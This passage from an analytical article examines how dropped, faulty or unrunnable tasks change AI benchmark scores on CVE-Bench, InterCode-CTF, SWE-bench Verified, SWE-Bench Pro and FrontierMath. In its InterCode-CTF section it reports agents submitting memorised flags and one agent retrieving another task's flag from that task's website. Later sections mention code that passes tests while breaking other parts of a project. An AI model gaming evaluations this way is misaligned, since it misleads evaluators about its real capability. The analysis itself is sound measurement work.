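Shaikh ran a different system, FORGE, on 603 of the same CVEs and reported a success rate of 67.8%. He started with all 841, removed 37 memory errors that his method could not handle and 11 entries without a weakness category, and selected 603 of the remaining 793 to cover a wide range of flaws, languages and projects. CVE-Genie had reproduced 316 of the 603, or 52%, almost the same share as in the full dataset, so FORGE's success rate also covers CVEs that CVE-Genie failed to reproduce. If FORGE would have failed on all 48 excluded CVEs, and the 603 are typical of the 793, its success rate on the full dataset would be about 64%.

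The overlap lets us measure the success rate on tasks that a solvability filter would have removed. FORGE succeeded on 227 of the 316 CVEs that CVE-Genie had reproduced (71.8%) and on 182 of the 287 that it had not (63.4%). If the benchmark had included only CVE-Genie's successes, FORGE's measured success rate would have been 71.8% instead of 67.8%, an error of 4 percentage points. The restriction would have removed nearly half the tasks, but the error is small because the two success rates are close.

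The gap might be wider for an agent that attacks the original software. Many of CVE-Genie's failures came from rebuilding the original project. FORGE avoids that step by writing a small application that uses the vulnerable software package and attacking that instead. It also designs the application to make an attack possible, for example by letting error messages reach the attacker. FORGE counts an attack as successful if a second language model judges that it triggered the flaw, even if it did no damage. By a stricter standard, which requires significant harm such as stolen data, FORGE succeeded on 328 of the 603, or 54%. Shaikh warns that the two systems' rates are not directly comparable.

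FORGE's results also show how much a success rate can rise when tasks the system failed are left out. FORGE could not build a working application for 179 of the 603 CVEs, and it triggered the flaw in 409 of the 424 it did build. Leaving out the 179 raises its success rate by almost 29 points, from 67.8% to 96.5%. The higher rate is a fair measure of how well FORGE attacks applications it has already built, but only the lower one measures how often it gets from a CVE entry to a working attack. Shaikh publishes both and puts the lower one in his abstract.

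### How many vulnerabilities CVE-Bench may have dropped

The reproduction rates from these studies give a rough estimate of how many candidates might have been tried to get CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. The table shows the estimate for each rate. Its last two columns show the largest possible inflation, assuming an agent would have failed every dropped task.

| Share of candidates reproduced, taken from | Candidates | Dropped | Most that a 12.5% score could be too high | Most that a 90% score could be too high |
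|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, after debugging (95.9%) | 42 | 2 | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| Mu and colleagues, before debugging (54.9%) | 73 | 33 | 6 points | 41 points |
| Ullah and colleagues (50.9%) | 79 | 39 | 6 points | 44 points |

The first row is plausible if the CVE-Bench team persisted with difficult cases. They spent 5 to 24 hours on each vulnerability they reproduced, which is far more than the 45 minutes CVE-Genie had per run and about as long as the analysts in the 2018 study spent. But this does not show how soon they gave up on the vulnerabilities they failed to reproduce. Dropping two vulnerabilities would hardly change the success rate, but dropping 39 could change it a great deal for a model that scores 90%.

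Even with 39 tasks dropped, the largest possible error is unlikely, because an agent that solves 90% of the kept tasks would probably solve some of the dropped ones. If its success rate were only 8 points lower on the dropped tasks, as FORGE's was on the CVEs that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce, the score would be about 4 points too high.

The team may also have left some candidates untried. They say their benchmark matches the size of Cybench, an earlier hacking benchmark with 40 tasks, so 40 may have been a target. If they started with the vulnerabilities that looked simplest to reproduce, stopping at 40 would have tilted the benchmark towards easy tasks.

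## InterCode-CTF: one hacking benchmark with several denominators

CVE-Bench does not report how many vulnerabilities were dropped. Several groups that use InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 school-level hacking exercises, have listed the task numbers of those they dropped, so readers can recalculate the success rates. This matters most for the benchmark's best-known result, a 95% success rate on 85 tasks. The paper reporting that result compares it with another agent's 72% on all 100.

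### The 100 tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a hacker tries to find a secret string, the flag, in a file, program or server with a deliberate weakness. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) collected 100 of these exercises from picoCTF, a computer security competition for high-school students. The exercises run on *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a framework for running agents in containers. There are 33 exercises in general skills, 27 in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), 19 in cryptography, 15 in forensics, 4 in binary exploitation (making a compiled program misbehave) and 2 in web exploitation.

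InterCode-CTF includes only tasks that two of its researchers had solved. They tried exercises on the picoCTF website, copied the ones they solved into the container, and solved them again there. They needed 3.5 minutes per task on average and up to 15 for difficult ones. They don't say how many exercises they failed to solve. A perfect score would only show that an agent can do what two people with basic security skills did in a few minutes per task. The procedure also means that every task had a working solution in 2023, so if a task can't be solved now, something has broken since.

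### Four results

In the original test, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, with at most ten turns for each (a turn is one command and its output). Google DeepMind later tested its Gemini 1.0 models on 81 tasks. In 2024, EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools such as a debugger, solved 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported that an agent built at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The last two columns of the table give the worst-case bounds on all 100 tasks.

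| Test | Solved | Published rate | If the agent would fail every excluded task | If it would solve every one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original test | 40 of 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 30% | 24% | 43% |
| EnIGMA | 72 of 100 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Palisade agent | 81 of 85 | 95% | 81% | 96% |

The exclusions can't explain the rise from DeepMind's result to Palisade's. Even if Gemini had solved all 19 of its excluded tasks and the Palisade agent had solved none of its 15, their scores would still be 38 points apart.

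Turtayev and colleagues also report that GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, but out of 85, or 47%. This result comes from a new baseline run, again with ten turns per task, and the number of successes matches the original by coincidence. In the original test, GPT-4 solved none of the four binary exploitation tasks, three of which are among the 15 tasks that Palisade excluded. At most 12 of its original 40 successes were therefore on excluded tasks, so it solved between 28 and 40 of the remaining 85, or 33% to 47%.

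### The 15 tasks Palisade left out

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade excluded task 59 because its flag came from a website's metadata, which no longer matches the stored answer. The task is defective, so leaving it out corrects the benchmark. They also found that the stored flag for task 15 was in the wrong format, but they could fix it, so they kept the task.

Twelve tasks needed internet resources that were unavailable. A task is defective if its server has shut down for good, but if the server still runs and the evaluators' container cannot reach it, the task is impossible only in that test environment. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) excluded seven of the twelve because their servers were no longer operating. It kept the other five, so their status is unclear.

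The remaining two tasks, 55 and 56, required vision. People can solve them by looking at an image, so they are valid tests of a capability the agent lacked. GPT-4o, which chose the agent's commands, can process images, which suggests that the limit was in the software around it. Excluding the two tasks is reasonable when testing text-only agents, but it biases an estimate of how many school-level hacking tasks AI can solve.

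If all twelve internet tasks are defective, the correct denominator is 87 and the Palisade agent's success rate is between 93% and 95%. If only the seven tasks with confirmed dead servers are defective, the denominator is 92 and the success rate is between 88% and 96%. The 81% in the table is too low in both cases.

The exclusions matter more within categories than overall. Palisade dropped three of the four binary exploitation tasks but only one of the 27 reverse engineering tasks. Turtayev and colleagues count binary exploitation among the categories their agent has saturated, with a score of 100%, but that score comes from one task. On the original four tasks, the score could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how many of the three dropped tasks the agent would have solved.

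### The lead over EnIGMA

The Palisade agent's published success rate is 23 points higher than EnIGMA's. If the tasks Palisade excluded count as failures, the lead falls to 9 points. A fairer comparison would use the same 85 tasks for both agents, but we can't tell from EnIGMA's total of 72 successes how many were on the other 15.

If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its rate on the shared tasks is 72 out of 85, or 85%, and the Palisade agent leads by 11 points. If it solved all 15, its rate is 57 out of 85, or 67%, and the lead is 28 points. EnIGMA would have had to solve about 11 of the 15 for the published lead of 23 points to hold on the shared tasks, which is unlikely if the seven servers were already down when it ran. If it failed those seven tasks and the two that required vision, it solved at most six of the 15, and the lead is between 11 and 18 points.

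Extra attempts might account for much of Palisade's remaining lead over EnIGMA. Wei and colleagues' overview of earlier tests lists EnIGMA as having had no repeated attempts, whereas Palisade allowed five. They also tested an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. It solved about 58% of them in one attempt, 75% within five and 81% within ten. The 17-point gain from allowing five attempts is about as large as Palisade's whole plausible lead. The gain would probably be smaller for EnIGMA, which already solved most of the tasks in one attempt.

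### Four exclusion lists that disagree

Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests backed by the UK's AI Security Institute, omits 22 tasks from its version of the benchmark. Its *InterCode* page compares its list of omitted tasks with DeepMind's. The next table combines that comparison with the lists from Palisade and from Wei and colleagues.

| Task numbers | DeepMind | Turtayev and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Inspect Evals |
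|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 29, 66, 87, 88, 89, 95 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 39, 42, 43, 62, 73 | Excluded | Excluded | Kept | Excluded |
| 9, 16, 20, 35, 41, 54, 57 | Excluded | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
| 55, 56 | Accounts differ | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |
| 59 | Accounts differ | Excluded | Kept | Kept |
| 1 | Kept | Kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| 7, 14 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
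| 23, 30, 31, 58, 90, 91, 94 | Excluded in its appendix | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Between them, the four lists contain 32 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, and they agree on seven.

It is unclear which tasks DeepMind excluded. According to Inspect Evals, the appendix of DeepMind's report excludes 26 tasks, but the main text mentions only 19. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade write that DeepMind excluded the same 15 tasks as they did and seven more, for a total of 22. These counts would leave 74, 81 and 78 tasks, and only 19 exclusions fit the published score of 24 out of 81. The two accounts also conflict on tasks 55, 56 and 59, which DeepMind kept according to Inspect Evals and dropped according to Palisade. The discrepancy hardly affects Gemini's success rate, since 24 successes are about 30% to 32% of any of the three totals.

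There was a good reason to exclude at least one of the 26 tasks, because task 90 duplicates task 5. Palisade kept both so its results would stay comparable with earlier research.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different rules about internet access. Inspect Evals drops every task it considers to need an internet connection, while Palisade dropped only those whose online resources were unavailable. This explains the seven tasks in the third row. The Palisade agent failed only four tasks, so it must have solved at least three of those seven. If Palisade had also dropped those seven, its score would have been between 74 out of 78 (95%) and 78 out of 78.

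Wei and colleagues excluded Task 1 because essential files were missing, and Inspect Evals excluded it because it needs the internet, but the Palisade agent solved it by searching a disk image with forensic tools and printing the flag. All three results can be right if the missing files were available online.

Scores from different task lists are therefore hard to compare, even when they look close. In February 2026, Inspect Evals reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73 of 78 tasks, or 93.6%, slightly below Palisade's 95% from 2024. But the 78 include the two vision tasks and the one with the outdated answer. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed those three, it solved 73 of the other 75, or 97%.

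### What else raised the scores

Palisade excluded the same tasks from all its experiments, leaving 85, so its results show how much an agent's design matters. With a simple design and one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26. Ten attempts raised this to 43. In the final design, GPT-4o wrote down its reasoning before each command, had up to 30 turns, and received a plan from a stronger model, o1-preview. That agent solved 81 tasks within five attempts.

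Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the final agent at a time. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini had the largest effect, lowering the total to 71. The agent solved 73 tasks without a feature that forces the model's output into a fixed format, and 77 with ten turns instead of 30. Removing either the extra software packages or the planning step left the total at 78. None of these changes alone accounts for most of the improvement.

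They also tuned the agent on the tasks they used to score it. They read its logs, installed tools it had tried to use, and tried another design specifically for the tasks it still failed, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by developing their agents' improved workflows on 54 tasks and testing them on 36 others.

Two later tests of the same small model, Qwen3-8B, allow a rough comparison between the effect of exclusions and the effect of the set-up. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) left out nine tasks that they could not set up, and the model solved 38 of the other 91 (41.8%). In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) kept all 100 tasks and measured 23%. Counting the nine excluded tasks as failures lowers the *Cyber-Zero* score to 38%, so the exclusions explain about 4 of the 19 points between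 the two results. The other 15 must come from differences in the set-up and from chance. For example, Zhuo and colleagues allowed 40 turns instead of 20 and gave the model a version of EnIGMA's specialised tools.

Answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck on one task and submitted flags from other tasks. They then told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they take as a sign that the tasks were easy. If the main agent also solved all nine, removing them would leave it with 72 out of 76, still 95%.

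This test cannot rule out that a model remembers how to solve a task but not its flag. Participants in these competitions often publish their solutions, and Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 of these write-ups to train their models, leaving out those from competitions used in their tests. Turtayev and colleagues describe a more telling case in which their agent, while working on task 16, visited a website belonging to task 54 and retrieved that task's flag. They conclude that the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

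The tasks with dead servers could be a better check for leaked answers. If the flag was stored only on the server, an agent that still submits it has almost certainly seen it before.

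## SWE-bench: removing faulty coding tasks and tasks that would not run

SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, allows a more direct comparison than InterCode-CTF, where readers can only estimate how an agent would have done on the tasks its testers left out. OpenAI published one model's success rate on SWE-bench before and after a review that removed about two thirds of the tasks, and the rate doubled. The reviewers were looking for faulty tasks rather than hard ones, but they rejected long tasks far more often than short ones, so the increase may reflect some selection bias as well as the removal of faulty tasks.

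### What a SWE-bench task contains

SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks made from issues and their fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a public message in which a user reports a fault in the software. When a programmer writes a fix, the project's maintainers can add it to the code, often with new tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's repository (its collection of code files) as it stood before the fix. It edits the files, and the grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, checks whether the agent solved the problem. The second set, which passed both before and after, checks whether the agent broke something else. An agent succeeds only if its code passes both sets.

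OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes three common faults in these tasks. Some tests are so specific that they reject correct solutions, some issues are too vague to show what the solution should do, and some test environments make tests fail whatever the agent submits. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, the agent's code must display a warning worded exactly as in the original fix, but the programmers chose that wording in a later discussion that the agent cannot read.

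The original fix passes this test, so the task isn't defective in the strict sense, and running the reference solution would not reveal the fault. But an agent could produce that solution only by guessing the wording or remembering it from training. Anthropic also notes that some of the original tasks are impossible without outside information, such as the error message a solution should return.

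### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI worked with the researchers who built SWE-bench and with 93 software developers experienced in Python. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks sampled at random from the benchmark. They rated from 0 to 3 whether the issue was too vague to be a fair test and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task. The developers could also report other serious problems, and they estimated how long a developer would need for the fix if the task were sound.

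OpenAI used the most severe of the three judgements, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. At least one developer found the issue too vague in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. About 539 tasks remained, and OpenAI selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many tasks that take more than an hour as possible and drew the rest at random.

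The rule was deliberately strict, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably removed too many tasks. If each of the three developers independently objected to 10% of the sound tasks, the rule would remove 27% of them.

The developers did not have to solve the tasks they reviewed, so this is not a solvability filter. Their judgements could still depend on difficulty. They had time to get to know the code but were not necessarily experts in the projects, and an issue that looks vague to a newcomer may be clear to someone who has worked on the project for years.

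### GPT-4o's score before and after

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with several scaffolds, the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions. With the best one, Agentless, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

These two results give an estimate of GPT-4o's success rate on the removed tasks. The review kept 31.7% of the tasks. If the 500 are typical of those, the kept tasks contributed 0.317 × 33.2, or 10.5 points, to the original 16%. The remaining 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of them. Roughly a third of its successes on the original benchmark were therefore on tasks that the review rejected.

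The correct success rate for sound tasks depends on how many of the rejected tasks were actually sound. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-4o passed no faulty tasks.

| Share of removed tasks that were sound (hypothetical) | GPT-4o's success rate on all sound tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 16% |

The published 33.2% is about right if a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. If half were sound, the published rate is about 9 points too high. It is unlikely that only 10% were sound, because GPT-4o would have had to solve about 80% of those sound tasks, a far higher share than it solved of the tasks OpenAI kept. If GPT-4o passed some faulty tasks by luck or from memory, all the rates in the table are somewhat too high.

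### Whether easier tasks explain the rise

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are easier than the original ones, according to the developers' time estimates. They estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the original tasks in less than an hour, compared with 91% of the Verified tasks. Of the 500, 196 would take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 over an hour.

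The review therefore removed long tasks at a much higher rate. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, and 45 of those (12%) are in the final set. About 37% of the shorter tasks passed the review. The final draw can't explain this difference, since it favoured the longer tasks. Long tasks may really be faulty more often, because a large fix leaves more room for tests of details missing from the issue. The developers who reviewed the tasks may also have been quicker to call a complicated issue vague.

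The loss of long tasks can explain only a small part of GPT-4o's gain. If GPT-4o had failed every task of more than an hour and solved the shorter ones at the same rate in both sets, the higher share of shorter tasks would have raised its score from 16% to about 19%, still far below 33.2%. A shift from medium tasks to very short ones could also have raised the score.

OpenAI tested the explanation by comparing success rates within each difficulty band, averaged over all the scaffolds. If the new set merely contained more easy tasks, the rate for tasks of under 15 minutes, for example, should have stayed the same. Instead, success rates rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers had chosen to be easier, gave a different result. Success rates within each band appeared to be the same as on the original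 benchmark, although overall scores were much higher. (In August 2024, the best agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark.)

This is good evidence that the change in the mix of bands did not cause the whole rise. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the rise is a correction, because tasks within a band also differ in difficulty. A 20-minute fix and a 55-minute fix belong to the same band, and if the review removed more of the longer fixes, success rates within the band would rise even if every task were sound.

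The time estimates are also rough. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a small trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which engineers fixed six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. With errors that large, many hard tasks will be in the easy bands, and removing them could look like removing faulty tasks.

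Repairing the tasks would have separated the two causes better than removing them. OpenAI could have added the exact warning to the scikit-learn issue and run GPT-4o again. If it then passed, the missing information had caused the failure, and if it still failed, the task was probably too hard. The faults are real, and removing the faulty tasks probably caused a large part of the rise, but nobody knows how many of the 17 points came from removing difficult tasks that were sound.

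The verdict also depends on which tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. Brand and Denain call SWE-bench Verified a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding" because its issues are clearly written and have well-defined solutions. Engineers often receive vague requests and have to work out what the person wants. A measure of how often agents can handle such requests should include vague issues, but the original SWE-bench would also be a poor test of this, because agents could not question the person who wrote an issue and the tests often accepted only one reading of the request.

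### Runs on fewer than 500 tasks

Several developers then reported scores on only part of SWE-bench Verified because some tasks would not run properly on their computers. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks. It listed them by name in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* and reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the other 477, or 52.1% if all 23 are counted as failures.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the same 23 omissions but gives only the score on the remaining 477 tasks. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI's description of its own tests. Its score of 63.7% comes from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which collects Anthropic's official results. The last two columns of the table give the worst-case bounds on all 500 tasks.

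| Model | Tasks run | Published score | If it would fail every missing task | If it would solve every one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |

The 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches the score Brand and Denain give for the model without a custom scaffold, so both the partial and the full figure seem to have been in circulation. The four models in the table would rank in the same order whatever their results on the missing tasks.

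GPT-5's lead over Anthropic's best model at the time is less secure. OpenAI called GPT-5's result state of the art, and Keenable lists a Claude model at 74.5%, 0.4 points lower. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's releases after Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would need to solve about 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead on the full set. If all 23 are counted as failures, it falls 3 points behind.

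OpenAI later ran the missing tasks. Five weeks after GPT-5's release, it announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the problem and would report on all 500 tasks from then on. The 23 tasks had therefore failed to run only in OpenAI's test environment, and they belonged in the count. GPT-5 scored 72.8% on the full set, according to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. That puts it 1.7 points behind the Claude model, so the omission changed a ranking, although a difference that small on 500 tasks could easily be due to chance. The two companies also used different prompts and tools.

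The two GPT-5 scores imply that it solved about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, or 29%, compared with 74.9% of the others. If so, tasks that were hard to run were also much harder for the model, and leaving them out raised its score by about 2 points. This estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI may have changed the set-up between the two tests and a model's score varies from run to run. A one-point change in the 500-task score would move the estimate for the 23 tasks by about 22 points.

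Epoch AI's own omissions had almost no effect on GPT-5 Mini's score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for reasons such as tests that need a network connection or software versions that conflict. It took GPT-5 Mini's results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where all 500 tasks run, and removed the same 16. The score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%, so GPT-5 Mini had solved about 10 of the 16, almost the same share as of the rest. At least one model on the leaderboard had solved 11 of them. Epoch AI also calculates that the effect could be at most 3.2 points, for a model that fails all 16 and solves every other task.

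These omissions are small beside the two thirds that the 2024 review removed. They mattered for GPT-5 only because its lead was even smaller.

### The audit of tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising more slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports progress from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. Measured from GPT-5's score of 72.8% on all 500 tasks, the gain would be about 8 points instead of 6.

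OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that a correct solution does not need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three issues, but the agent was given only one and had to pass the tests for all three. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

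The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not check the other 362 tasks. All 82 had passed the 2024 review, in which an objection from any one of three developers was enough to remove a task.

The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark was faulty. This was lower than OpenAI's estimate, even though they applied a strict standard. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Whether an issue gives enough information is partly a matter of opinion, so any success rate that leaves out faulty tasks depends on who judges the tasks.

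According to OpenAI, the faults made the 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. That is 485 of 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and memory is one possible explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some issues or their original fixes. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a setting around version 4.1. The engineers may also have been too pessimistic about what a good programmer can infer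 from the surrounding code. We can't tell from high scores alone which explanation is right.

This makes it hard to correct a score by leaving the faulty tasks out. A model that scores 80.9% has solved about 404 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, its success rate on the other 418 is 97%. If it passed 31 of them, the rate is 89%. The corrected score therefore depends on how the model did on the faulty tasks, so evaluators would have to publish results for individual tasks to make the correction possible.

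### Why audits of failures raise scores

An audit that covers only failed tasks can find tests that reject correct solutions but not tests that accept wrong ones, because a model that submits a wrong solution to such a task usually passes, which excludes the task from the audit. The audit therefore corrects faults that lower the success rate but leaves those that raise it.

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests rejected ten correct solutions and accepted ten incorrect ones. These errors cancel out, so the agent's true success rate is also 70%. If auditors check only the failures and correct the ten errors there, the measured rate rises to 80%, which is less accurate than the original result.

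Auditors also raise an agent's score when they wrongly reject tasks it failed. If all 100 tasks are sound but the auditors reject six of the 30 that the agent failed, its score rises from 70% to 74% (70 out of 94). If the six rejected tasks were instead spread randomly over all 100, the score would stay about the same on average.

Tests that accept wrong solutions are a known problem in SWE-bench. Brand and Denain cite research showing that some models' code passes a task's tests but breaks other parts of the project, and they warn that this may inflate scores. OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks provides little evidence of how common this problem is among the 362 that o3 solved reliably.

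Selecting tasks by one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. o3 often failed all 82 of the faulty tasks, so leaving them out would raise o3's score more than the score of a model that failed different tasks. OpenAI did not publish scores on the remaining 418 tasks, so this bias did not affect any score it published. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer benchmark.

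### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The newer benchmark was Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

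An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task in its repository and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, five engineers assessed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. In one broken task, the instructions showed a line of text with one space at the start, but the tests accepted only two spaces.

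This audit was less one-sided than the one on SWE-bench Verified, because it also covered tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers named it as the most common problem in 9.4%, or about 69 tasks. The large difference suggests that lax tests are harder to recognise than strict ones, even when reviewers are looking for them.

The other 445 tasks got no closer review, so the number of broken tasks among them is unknown. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal an unfair test than a lax one. Mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks with the flagged ones, without telling the engineers which were which, would have shown roughly how many faults the filter missed and how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

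Even if the engineers' count is exactly right, the model's success rate on the 482 sound tasks could be anything from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. Its score of 80.3% represents 587 successes, so at least 105 of them were on broken tasks. Lax tests could account for up to 69 of these, but the other 36 or more were on tasks whose tests or instructions should have made success difficult.

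## FrontierMath: a corrected problem set and a test made of unsolved problems

In 2026, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. It repaired most of the faulty problems and removed only a few, whereas OpenAI had removed faulty SWE-bench tasks. The best score on the hardest problems doubled between May and September 2026, partly because of this correction. Epoch AI has since published a second benchmark made up of problems that nobody had solved, so it has no solvability filter.

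### Problems with known answers

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the benchmark. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. Each of these took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

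The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct.

Grading of this kind requires a known answer, so Tier 4 includes only problems that their authors had solved or believed they had solved. Two of the 50 problems are public, and Epoch AI calculates scores on the other 48.

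OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. This result gives no sign that OpenAI's access raised the model's score.

### The correction of June 2026

Epoch AI had already fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, and regrading the stored answers showed that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it. The other had a wording error. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it.

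A much larger correction followed. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems and that people would check them. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied. The corrected version appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

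| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Repaired | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The 147 repaired and removed problems are 42% of the original 350, so Epoch AI counts the removed ones as faulty too. The new Tier 4 contains 43 of the original 50 problems, 12 of them changed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The list of changes gives only totals, not the individual errors or the reasons for removing seven Tier 4 problems instead of repairing them. If the stored answer to one of these problems was wrong and nobody could find the right one, the problem was defective as a test but may still have been a good mathematical question. Removing it would then have both corrected the benchmark and made it easier.

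The review covered the whole benchmark, so it was less one-sided than OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench tasks that o3 had failed. False successes are also less likely in FrontierMath, because a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the problem's author.

### Three systems on both versions

Epoch AI reports that all models' scores rose after the correction and that their ranking stayed similar. Scores on both versions are available for at least three systems: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a group of agents based on Gemini models. The original scores of the two GPT models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Digital Applied took the corrected scores from LM Council, a website that collects benchmark results. The numbers of solved problems in the table are inferred from the percentages.

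| System | Original set | Original successes out of the 41 remaining problems | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 41.5% | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 46.3% | 32 of 41 (78.0%) |
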